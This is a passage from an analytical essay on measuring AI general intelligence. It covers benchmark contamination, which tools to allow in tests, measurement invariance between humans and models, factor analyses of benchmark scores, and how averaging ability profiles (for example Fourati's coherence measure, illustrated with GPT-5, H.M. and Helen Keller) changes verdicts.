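Something similar happened with ImageNet, though contamination wasn't necessarily the cause. When researchers built a new set of photographs by the same procedure, the programs kept roughly the same ranking, but their accuracy changed considerably. Sühr and colleagues take this to show that benchmarks can be good for ranking models and still be poor measurements. This is a particular problem for comparisons with people, because a human pass mark such as 86% correct is based on accuracy rather than ranking.

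The usual defences against a model's prior exposure to a test are rewording the questions and keeping them private. Burnell and colleagues also recommend varying the format. Sühr and colleagues mention training all the models on the test's type of task before comparing them. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but it doesn't help in comparing them with people who haven't practised that type of task.

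None of these defences fully answers the objection to IQ tests. A program with rules for number series will also solve series that nobody has published. To find out whether it can reason about anything else, an evaluator has to give it a kind of problem its developers didn't prepare it for.

### A person with a notebook

Keeping test questions private doesn't determine what help a system may use to answer them. Hendrycks and colleagues think developers often use a model's strengths to cover up its weaknesses, and they call the results "capability contortions". One is to paste long texts into the input in place of memory. This takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and doesn't extend to tasks that build on weeks of experience. Another is to let the model search for facts. In their view, this hides both that the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training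 and that it has no lasting record of its own experiences. They suggest that real long-term memory might be a component that keeps adjusting the model as it learns.

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may be impossible to separate. Even if an evaluator could isolate the core model, its score wouldn't show how the product performs for users. For memory, Burnell and colleagues propose measuring how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever mechanism it uses.

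They acknowledge that this has awkward consequences. A model would become more intelligent whenever someone improved the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. If a system can look up historical events on the internet, a test of its memory for history becomes a test of internet search. They would decide which tools to allow separately for each test, and at least give people the same tools as the machine.

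Suppose a woman with severe amnesia writes everything down. An examiner asks her to name someone she met yesterday, and she finds the name in her notebook. Hendrycks and colleagues would take the notebook away, and she would score zero. Burnell and colleagues might count the notebook as part of the system, and then she would pass. But they would also have to give notebooks to everyone in the comparison group. Nearly all of them would pass too, so the test would no longer distinguish good memories from bad ones.

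The result with the notebook better predicts how she will do in a job where she can look things up. It is misleading for situations where she doesn't know there is anything to look up. If a colleague mentions a trip to Norway, someone with a normal memory may suddenly recall that a client in Oslo wanted a visit. The woman would have to suspect that her notebook contained something about Norway, and after a few years she might have thousands of pages to search. Fodor saw this difficulty in general thinking, where almost anything a person knows may matter.

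So a test of what she accomplishes could reveal her amnesia, even with the notebook, if it ran for months and often required her to connect things that nobody had told her to connect, but a test that lasted an afternoon probably wouldn't. Similarly, Burnell and colleagues can ignore mechanisms in AI if their memory tests are long and varied enough. With short tests, it is safer to remove the aids, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. An evaluator can also run the test with and without the aids and report both scores.

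### Tests that underrate machines

Human tests can make machines look less able than they are, as well as more able. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) distinguish performance, which is how well a system does on a task, from competence, which is its capacity to do the task under ideal conditions. A student might perform well without competence by cheating, or know the material but perform badly because of panic. Researchers take both possibilities seriously in people, but with language models they mostly look for the equivalent of cheating.

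A model may fail a test of an ability it has because the test also demands a different one. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank studied whether models know that "every child has studied" is correct and "every child have studied" is not. They asked models which sentence was better, and also checked which one the models gave a higher probability. Comparing probabilities often showed more knowledge of grammar. To answer the question, a model must be able to judge sentences explicitly, which knowing grammar doesn't require. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about tests of whether a model understands that people can have false beliefs. A model that can't answer in the required format may still give the right answer a higher probability.

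Unequal preparation can also distort a comparison. In one experiment, people did better than models on sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models got only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

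Models can also fail because they are given too little computation. Researchers can set how many times one experimental model repeats its internal processing. They gave it a sentence about someone who was making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. The model had to identify what was too big. After a few rounds it preferred "jars", and after more rounds it switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks". A researcher who had stopped it early would have concluded that it couldn't solve the problem.

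Researchers can use this approach to excuse any failure. Models did well on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" with the normal alphabet, but worse when Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell shuffled it. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool. Both explanations fit the lower scores. If a tool that only counts restores a model's performance, counting was probably the problem; if not, Lewis and Mitchell have the better explanation.

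Millière and Rathkopf describe a student who fails to solve a maths problem in her head but succeeds with pen and paper. They take this as a sign that she could do the maths all along, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues treat a model's written context as a way to hide a weakness. The two views are compatible because paper helps with memory, which makes it a fair aid when testing mathematics but not when testing memory. In general, an aid may supply anything except the ability under test. This rule is harder to apply to reasoning, because it isn't obvious how much of reasoning consists of holding intermediate results in mind.

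Evaluators may also dismiss a machine's success because its method isn't human. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism. If a model has learned a general method for adding numbers, it can add, even if no person uses that method. Memorising a table of sums wouldn't count as being able to add, because the model would fail on any sum that isn't in the table.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, warn of the opposite mistake, inferring from humanlike results that a machine works like a human mind. Their main example is Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million decisions by participants in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, but Da Pelo and colleagues found that, on a standard task about learning from rewards, other models could do comparably well after receiving only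 information about how the task works. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that Centaur thinks as people do. This doesn't conflict with Millière and Rathkopf, who never claim that a competent machine must work like a human mind. But a machine that uses a different method may fail where no person would, so an evaluator has to look for such failures.

Evaluators sometimes forget that people make mistakes too. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word for judging other creatures or machines against an inflated idea of human ability. For example, a researcher might require near-perfect grammar from a model while excusing a person's errors as slips.

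One remedy is to keep the task the same and adapt how the examinee receives it and responds. Examiners already do this when they give a blind person a spoken test. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo propose it for any examinee, including animals and machines, on the condition that the adapted version neither adds nor hides information about the task. That condition is hard to meet. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues give models Raven's matrices in words as well as in pictures. A description such as "two shaded circles" identifies features that a person looking at the picture would have to notice, so it may give away part of the solution.

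### Evidence for invariance

To test for invariance directly, researchers would give the same test to many people and many machines, estimate the intercept and loading of each question in both groups, and compare them. If the loadings match, each question is related to the ability about equally strongly in both groups. To say that a machine has *as much* of an ability as a person, researchers also need the intercepts to match.

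Similar average scores don't show that a test measures the same thing in a machine as in people. In personality tests, for example, people rate statements about themselves from 1 to 5, and the scoring reverses the scale for about half of the statements. A program that answers 4 to everything therefore scores 4 on about half of them and 2 on the rest, for an average of about 3. In one human sample, the averages for the five main traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the program would look like a fairly typical person even though its answers didn't depend on the content of the statements.

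Sühr and colleagues compared people's answers on a personality test with GPT-4's. For people, the statement "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" has a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait accounts for 36% of the differences in their answers. When they gave GPT-4 the whole test 100 times, the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for about 6% of the differences. They had to leave out 18 of the 60 statements because GPT-4 answered each of them the same way every time.

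This is good evidence against using that test on GPT-4, but weaker evidence against using tests of ability, because rating yourself as inventive is very different from solving a problem that has a right answer. The study also compares differences between 470 people with differences between 100 runs of one model. In the study of daily performance described earlier, even the variation within each person over time had a different structure from the variation between people. Such a mismatch could therefore appear without any difference between human and machine minds. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating one model as a population is disputable.

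An alternative is to use many different models, but it is unclear which ones to include. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500, many of them modified versions of the same few originals. Counting each as a separate individual would treat closely related models as if they were independent.

Other evidence can help where samples are poor. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (Donvito and Lieto, 2026) compares errors and response times as well as accuracy. If people and machines find the same questions hard and make the same mistakes, the test is more likely to measure something similar in both. Researchers can also change a model and see whether its scores change as expected, which addresses Borsboom's requirement that the ability cause the score. The experiments that disrupted selected neurons come close to this, because they showed that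 different formal reasoning tasks have something in common inside the machine. They did not show whether people's scores on the same tasks depend on the same ability.

There is very little evidence of invariance for the lists of abilities now in use. Hendrycks and colleagues report no comparison of loadings or intercepts between people and AI models. Burnell and colleagues say researchers still have to show how a machine's scores on each faculty relate to its real-world performance. They plan a comparison with a sample of people, which would produce some of the data needed to test for invariance. The percentages they intend to calculate from it are not such a test, but they also suggest using item-response models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each examinee's ability. With enough different AI systems, researchers could use item-response models to check whether the questions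 that are hard for people are also hard for machines of similar ability.

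## Whether AI models' abilities vary together and predict new results

People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, which led Spearman to propose a general factor. Researchers now have scores for hundreds of AI models on the same benchmarks, so they can check whether the same is true of AI. *AI Cartography* (2026) observes that many leaderboards treat each benchmark as a measure of a distinct ability, in effect assuming that the scores don't vary together. If that were right, a model's score in mathematics wouldn't help predict its score in history. If all benchmarks instead measured the same thing, an evaluator could replace separate tests of ten abilities with one good test.

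To study whether models' abilities vary together and predict new results, researchers use factor analysis with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) calls the analogy with people mathematical rather than cognitive, because the method finds patterns in scores without assuming that models think as people do.

Some researchers use principal component analysis instead of factor analysis, which measures only what the tests share. The first principal component is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of all the differences between models, including differences on just one test, so it accounts for a higher percentage than a common factor does. If five tests all correlate at 0.5, a single common factor accounts for 50% of the differences in scores, while the first component accounts for $(1 + 4 \times 0.5)/5 =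 60\%$.

### From three factors to one

Ryan Burnell, later the first author of the DeepMind proposal, led one of the earliest of these studies, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023). It analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The correlations between tasks averaged 0.56, and three factors explained 82% of the differences between models. The researchers interpreted the factors as comprehension (such as answering questions about a passage), reasoning (such as maths problems) and language modelling (predicting the next word).

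With so few models, the three factors fitted the data poorly by the usual standards, but a second method that works better on small samples found nearly the same groups of tasks. Instruction tuning, extra training that makes a model follow requests, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) and worse language modelling (−0.50). This is hard to explain if a single ability produces all the scores. But one small tuned model did far worse at language modelling than any other, and it may account for much of the negative correlation.

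Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 models from a public website and had 591 left after removing near-duplicates. They chose 12 tests to represent four of the broad abilities in CHC theory: fluid reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematical knowledge. Scores on all the tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, but the tests did not group into the four abilities. They found that the scores were best described by a general factor behind all 12 tests and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading.

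The general factor accounted for 66% of the differences in scores, compared with 40 to 50% in people. Part of this gap comes from the tests. Half of them had at least 300 questions, too many for a person to answer without tiring, and tests that long give very reliable scores, which raises correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. None of the tests covered spatial ability, and the three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or more, so they were practically the same test. But even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test, also quite similar to one another, correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

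In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied principal component analysis to the benchmark scores of 77 models from 21 families, each a set of models that one developer trains in a similar way at different sizes. The first component, a weighted average of all the benchmarks, captured nearly 80% of the differences between models. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, the third mainly reflected programming, and the three together captured about 97%.

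Newer studies also find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the differences between 156 models on ten popular benchmarks. It treats this as a fault in the benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the figure at almost 70%, but also reports that up to three components were larger than chance would produce.

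The highest figure, 90%, comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which covers 19 models and five benchmarks. The paper also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming test and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge. The 90% figure doesn't reflect this weak correlation because MMLU-Pro wasn't one of the five benchmarks.

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Differences explained |
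|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | 82% by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | 66% by a general factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Principal components | Nearly 80% by the first component |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% by one factor |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% by the first component |

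The early result of three factors conflicts with the others less than it seems, because the three factors mostly correlated with one another (0.51 for comprehension and reasoning). A general factor could therefore lie above them, as *g* does in CHC theory. The 2023 study also included tests of raw next-word prediction, which the later studies mostly left out. As with people, the factors found in AI models depend on which tests researchers choose and which models take them.

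### One scale for all models

Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, goes further and gives each model a single number, its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a method for putting the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on the same scale. In simplified form, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

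$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If $\alpha_b$ is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models took both tests. For example, if an old model took only easy benchmarks and a new one took only hard benchmarks, the scores of models released in between that took both would show how much harder the new benchmarks are.

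The formula assumes that one number per model is enough, so the index can't be evidence that it is. Correlations between benchmarks are better evidence. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also looks for patterns beyond the general component, comparing each component with the largest ones that appear in random data of the same shape. Besides the large general component, only one came close to exceeding what chance would produce. Models high on this component were good at tasks that require many actions and bad at vision and maths. The component's joking name, "Claudiness", refers to Anthropic's Claude models.

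Even if a single scale ranks models well, the distances between them are less meaningful than their order. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 115 to 130 isn't really the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100. A different formula could change the gaps between models without changing their order.

### The effect of training budgets

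Developers train language models on much the same text, with similar designs, but with very different amounts of data and computation. A bigger budget could improve both a model's programming and its knowledge of history, even if the two skills had nothing else in common. Similarly, towns with large budgets tend to have better roads, libraries and swimming pools than poor towns. A factor analysis of towns would probably find a strong general factor, even though good roads don't improve libraries.

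Let a model's scores in programming and history be

$$x = c + e_1, \qquad y = c + e_2$$

Here $c$ is what the model gains from its training budget, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are everything else, which we assume to be unrelated. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ each have a standard deviation of 1 and $c$ has a standard deviation of $s$, the correlation between the scores is

$$r = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + 1}$$

If budgets vary widely, so that $s = 2$, the correlation is 0.8. Among models with similar budgets, where $s$ might be 0.5, it is only 0.2, even though the two skills are equally unrelated in both cases. Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own data, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

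The 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues reports enough to allow a rough check. Comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51 across the 29 models, but model size correlated at 0.70 with comprehension and 0.51 with reasoning. The correlation that remains after allowing for size is

$$\frac{0.51 - 0.70 \times 0.51}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.70^2)(1 - 0.51^2)}} \approx 0.25$$

By the same calculation, the correlation between comprehension and language modelling falls from 0.43 to 0.14, and the correlation between reasoning and language modelling falls from 0.22 to about zero. These figures are very uncertain because there are only 29 models, but they suggest that size accounted for much of the overlap between the three factors.

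In the larger sample of Ilić and Gignac, size explained only about a quarter of the differences in the general factor. Size is only part of a training budget, however, because a developer can also train a small model on more data. Ruan and colleagues estimated the total computation from both. Within each family, they found that a model's general capability $S_m$ rose in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of its training computation $C_m$:

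$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ describe how efficiently family $f$ turns computation into capability. A straight line through a family of three to five models is weak evidence by itself, but the pattern held across many families.

The many near-copies among public models could also inflate the correlations. Ilić and Gignac got similar results with samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, which is reassuring. But their strictest filter compared the models' names and sizes, so two versions of the same model could both have stayed in the sample if their names were very different.

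Schooling raises a similar doubt about people. A child who attends a good school for twelve years will probably read and calculate better than one who leaves after six, and this alone would make the two skills correlate. But schooling is unlikely to fully explain *g*. According to Gignac, *g* is already stable at about age three, before school begins, and he and Ilić cite studies that found a general factor in dogs, deer and orangutans. Schooling also varies much less than training budgets do. Few adults in one country have had ten times as much schooling as others, whereas some models in Ilić and Gignac's sample were hundreds of times larger than others.

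Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their general factor reflects intelligence, which requires coping with new problems, or achievement from training on similar ones. They therefore call it "artificial general ability" rather than "artificial general intelligence."

Better experiments could separate these explanations. A researcher could train one of two copies of a model further on programming alone, then test both on history, logic and translation. If the extra training improved all of these, the skills would have something in common besides a training budget. Researchers could also compare models with equal budgets but different training material. Existing experiments already count against a single shared mechanism, because disrupting the neurons most important for one domain did little harm in others. But suppressing Claude's shared workspace damaged several very different skills at once,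 so budgets may not be the whole explanation for models either.

### Rating what each question demands

Factor analysis infers abilities from how models differ. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead start with what each question requires. They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds. Five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how much time it takes. Zhou and colleagues left out working memory and processing speed, which they think reveal little about AI.

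OpenAI's model GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. For example, a question that asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. On a sample of questions, the average agreement between GPT-4o and the consensus of five people was 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues use only questions on which no other demand is higher. They fit a curve to the model's success at each level of demand $d$:

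$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{a(d - \theta)}}$$

The ability $\theta$ is the level of demand at which the model gets half the questions right, and $a$ is how quickly its success rate falls as demand rises. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had a natural science ability of 4.3 and answered 62% of the questions in this analysis correctly. If an evaluator added many copies of the hardest questions, the percentage would drop below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3.

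This ability depends only on one model's answers, while factor scores can change whenever researchers add new models to the sample. Zhou and colleagues measured 15 models this way. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained in step-by-step reasoning were better at logic and mathematics, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds, even when fairly small. The result on understanding other minds is based on only about 300 questions. But the overall pattern is good evidence against a single ability that rises with budget, because different changes to a model improve different groups of abilities.

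The profiles also suggest a simple way to predict failures. Suppose a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question requires level 4 on the second ability and the model has only level 2.

For their main predictions, however, Zhou and colleagues used random forests, statistical programs that combine many decision trees. They trained one for each AI model to predict its success on a question from the demand ratings and how easy the answer is to guess. They measured accuracy by how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.84 for questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for entirely new benchmarks. The best alternative, a language model they trained to predict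 success from the text of each question, also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and did much worse on new benchmarks.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which summarizes the version published in *Nature*, reports a prediction accuracy of about 88% for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The 2025 paper reports scores of 0.88 and 0.87 for these models on the measure just described, which is not the percentage of correct predictions.

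The random forest uses the demands of each question but not the model's ability profile. Its success shows that the ratings capture some of what makes questions hard for AI, but supports the profiles only indirectly. Part of that success also comes from how unusual, long or guessable the questions are, and none of these is an ability. Zhou and colleagues found that just six of their scales gave comparably good predictions. Ruan and colleagues used a few general components of weaker models' scores to predict how well GPT-4 would carry out tasks with many steps, so accurate prediction doesn't require many separate abilities. A stricter test of separate abilities would measure how much better the 18 ratings predict success than a single rating of overall difficulty does.

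The questions are another limitation. They are all in text, few demand much spatial or social understanding, and too few are hard enough to find the limits of the strongest models. When a model still succeeds often at level 5, its estimated ability depends partly on the assumed shape of the curve. Predictions on new benchmarks got worse mainly for the reasoning models, for which the prediction score fell by 0.05 to 0.11. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to gaps in the range of questions, which a larger collection could fill.

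### A strong general factor and a jagged profile

A general factor that explains most of the differences between models may seem hard to square with GPT-5's full marks in mathematics and zero for long-term memory storage. But the factor concerns differences among models, and the jagged profile comes from comparing models with people. Take these invented scores:

| | Science questions | Programming | Reading clocks |
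|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Model B | 75 | 65 | 15 |
| Model C | 90 | 80 | 20 |
| Typical adult | 40 | 10 | 98 |

The three models rank in the same order on every test, and the correlations between the tests are all 1, so a single factor explains all the differences between the models. Yet model C scores 50 points above the adult in science, 70 above in programming and 78 below in reading clocks.

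In symbols, the score of model $m$ on test $i$ is

$$x_{mi} = \mu_i + \lambda_i f_m + u_{mi}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average score of all the models on that test, and the other terms are the loading, the factor and everything else, as before. Correlations ignore the averages. If the clock scores all fell by another 10 points, the factor wouldn't change at all, though the models would be even further behind people. Comparing models with people means comparing $\mu_i$ with the average human score, and factor analysis discards $\mu_i$ at the start.

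An ability that all models lack produces no factor, just like an ability that all people share. Long-term memory storage, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero, may be an example. Benchmark designers also have little reason to keep a test on which all models score close to zero or close to 100%, since the scores barely differ between models. Studies of existing benchmarks are therefore likely to miss the greatest strengths and weaknesses that all models share.

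The same problem arises if an evaluator tries to place a person on a scale made for models. The adult in the table would rank below model A on science questions but far above model C on clocks, so no single position fits both results, even though one number describes each model perfectly. The Epoch index uses two AI models as reference points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a model's position between or above them doesn't show how close it is to a person. A few benchmarks may be enough to rank a new model among existing ones, but comparing it with people requires testing the abilities on which all models might be weak.

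## From separate scores to a judgement of the whole

Even if ten tests perfectly measured ten abilities in both machines and people, an evaluator would still have to combine the scores into one judgement. The argument's third premise is that the scores determine the overall judgement of the system. This could be false because different ways of combining the same scores may lead to different verdicts, or because a system may pass every test but be bad at using its abilities together.

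### Four kinds of average

Suppose system A scores 50 on each of two abilities, while system B scores 90 on one and 10 on the other. Their ordinary averages are equal, so anyone who thinks B's weakness should count against it needs another way to combine the scores.

Compensability is the degree to which a strength in one ability may make up for a weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, makes it adjustable with a formula called the generalized mean. For scores $s_1$ to $s_n$, it is

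$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \dots + s_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

A lower exponent $p$ allows less compensation. When $p$ is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and ten points gained on one ability make up for ten points lost on any other. As $p$ approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of the scores. Doubling one score then makes up for halving another. When $p$ is −1, the result is the harmonic mean, which is used to average speeds over equal distances. A driver who covers half the distance at 90 km/h and the other half at 10 km/h averages only 18 km/h, because the slow half takes up most of the time. As $p$ falls further, the result approaches the lowest score, however high the other scores are.

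| | System A (50 and 50) | System B (90 and 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 50 | 50 |
| Geometric mean | 50 | 30 |
| Harmonic mean | 50 | 18 |
| Lowest score | 50 | 10 |

The right average depends on how tasks use the abilities. Suppose B's scores are its chances of success, 90% and 10%. If half of its tasks need only the strong ability and half need only the weak one, it succeeds 50% of the time, which is the arithmetic mean. If every task needs both, and failures are independent, it succeeds 9% of the time. An evaluator who picks an average is therefore making a claim about how tasks in the world use these abilities, and the scores provide no evidence about that.

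Psychologists seldom have to worry about which mean to use, because most people's scores are fairly even. Someone who scores 90 on five abilities and 70 on five others has an arithmetic mean of 80, a geometric mean of 79.4 and a harmonic mean of 78.8. The choice matters much more for AI models, whose scores can range from zero to full marks.

Hendrycks and colleagues add up the scores, so a high score on one ability can fully make up for a low score on another. But they also compare a mind to an engine that is "ultimately constrained by its weakest components". An engine with a broken fuel pump has no power, however good its cylinders are. If the analogy is right, their overall score should be something closer to the lowest score.

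Fourati agrees with the analogy and thinks psychology supports it. Part of his evidence is the positive manifold, the tendency of people's scores on different ability tests to correlate positively. This is weak support, because a correlation between two abilities doesn't mean that a weakness in one holds back the other. His evidence that limited working memory and slow processing can hold back reasoning and learning is better. But that is a reason to penalise weaknesses in those two abilities, whereas his formula penalises a weakness in any ability equally.

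### GPT-5 and the value of a zero

Rescaled so that each ability has a maximum of 100, the profile that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 is 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. The arithmetic mean is 57. The zero, for long-term memory storage, makes the geometric mean zero as well, and the harmonic mean would require dividing by zero. To get a usable result, an analyst has to replace the zero with a small number, called a floor. With a floor of 1, the geometric mean is

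$$(90 \times 100 \times 100 \times 70 \times 40 \times 1 \times 40 \times 40 \times 60 \times 30)^{1/10} \approx 39$$

With a floor of 0.0001, the product is 10,000 times smaller. The mean is the tenth root of the product, so it falls by a factor of about 2.5, to 15. Fourati uses this lower floor, a millionth of full marks, and describes it as a minimal detectable competence.

Instead of choosing one exponent, Fourati averages $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1. He used the first version of GPT-5's scores, which averaged 58, and got 24. On the current scores, the same calculation gives 23, and the floor again makes a large difference:

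| Way of combining GPT-5's scores | Floor of 1 | Floor of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57 | 57 |
| Geometric mean | 39 | 15 |
| Harmonic mean | 9 | Almost 0 |
| Fourati's measure | 36 | 23 |

An analyst can't determine from the tests which floor to use. GPT-5 failed all nine parts of memory storage, but a model that remembered 1% of what it encountered would probably have failed them all too. Much of the difference between 36 and 23 therefore reflects an arbitrary choice of floor rather than anything known about GPT-5.

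For GPT-5, Fourati's measure mostly reflects one ability, memory storage, although he presents it as a measure of balance across all ten. He simulated a model whose memory storage score rises from 0 to 30 while its other scores stay the same. On the current scores, this raises the arithmetic mean from 57 to 60 and Fourati's measure from 23 to about 54. The improved model would still be very uneven, with full marks in mathematics and 30 for speed, but without a zero among its scores, Fourati's measure would be only about six points below the mean.

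The penalty also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the abilities. In an appendix, Fourati applies a weighted geometric mean to the scores for the parts of each ability. GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70 to 19, mostly because it failed the card sorting test, and its hearing score falls from 60 to almost nothing, because it got no points for rhythm, musical judgement or telling speech sounds apart. Fourati takes this as a sign that the published scores are inflated. But the same calculation would cut a person's hearing score from 90 to 25 if her only weakness was that she couldn't keep a beat, and if the list of parts were long enough, nearly everyone would get a zero on at least one of them.

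Fourati supports his measure with results from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which a system has to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on it, and he argues that these results fit his score of 24 much better than 58. He makes a similar comparison for GPT-4, whose score of 7 on his measure is close to its result of about 6% on a set of hard language tasks.

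These comparisons are weak evidence. Percentages on different tests aren't on the same scale, and test designers can make a score almost anything by choosing harder or easier questions. ARC-AGI-2 also doesn't test whether a model can remember things for days, the weakness that pulls GPT-5 down to 24. The match hasn't lasted well either. According to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had reached 95% on ARC-AGI-2 by September 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 90%. On Fourati's measure, with his floor, a model with full marks in nine abilities and zero for memory storage gets only 38. Scores on the two measures could have stayed close only if the new models had also gained a good long-term memory, and nobody has published their scores on the ten abilities.

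### H.M. and Helen Keller

People with very uneven abilities are a better test of these rules, because we have firmer opinions about their intelligence. H.M., the amnesic patient mentioned earlier, kept a normal IQ. The American author Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing as a small child, but she learned language through touch and earned a university degree.

We can generously assume that H.M. gets full marks for everything except memory storage, even though the sample questions for general knowledge include the name of the current president. Keller, reading the questions in braille, gets no marks for sight or hearing and loses the 80% of the working memory marks that depend on sounds or pictures. We can be generous to her too and assume she gets full marks for everything else, even though several other tests use pictures.

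| | GPT-5 | H.M., at best | Keller, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57 | 90 | 72 |
| Geometric mean, floor of 1 | 39 | 63 | 34 |
| Geometric mean, floor of 0.0001 | 15 | 25 | 5 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every average places Keller below H.M., and the geometric mean places her below GPT-5. Most people would say she had full general intelligence but lacked two of the usual ways of getting information. H.M. is harder to judge. He could follow a conversation and solve a puzzle, but he couldn't have held a job that required him to remember last week's decisions. His normal IQ doesn't settle the matter, because IQ tests mostly consist of short problems and questions about things people learned long ago, which hardly test the ability he lost.

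Changing $p$ can't fix this, because the generalized mean treats all abilities alike. It gives the same result for a zero in hearing as for a zero in memory storage. If we set aside the other tests that need hearing, a deaf person and an amnesic with otherwise perfect scores would both get 38 on Fourati's measure. Someone who thinks amnesia is a greater loss to general intelligence than deafness has to reject the generalized mean for every value of $p$.

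Unequal weights don't fully solve the problem. An evaluator could give sight and hearing no weight, and Keller would score well, but so would a machine that can't perceive its surroundings. Keller could still learn about the world through touch. Hendrycks and colleagues leave touch off their list, so the sense that did most to make up for her blindness and deafness adds nothing to her score.

A more complicated rule could fit her case. For example, an evaluator could count only a system's best sense, and then take the lowest of the essential scores:

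$$\min\big(\text{reasoning},\ \text{memory},\ \max(\text{sight},\ \text{hearing},\ \text{touch})\big)$$

Burnell and colleagues similarly suggest in a footnote that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. The rule lets one sense replace another but doesn't let a good sense replace memory. To write it, however, the evaluator already had to know which abilities can replace each other, and that depends on the task. Touch can replace sight for reading but not for judging whether a distant car is moving, and a notebook can replace H.M.'s memory for appointments but not for faces.

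So no fixed rule that uses only the ten scores fits both people unless it includes a view about what each ability is for. Keller's case shows that some rules are clearly worse than others, which means not every weighting is arbitrary, but evaluators need evidence from outside the profile to find the better ones.

### Ten specialists behind a switch

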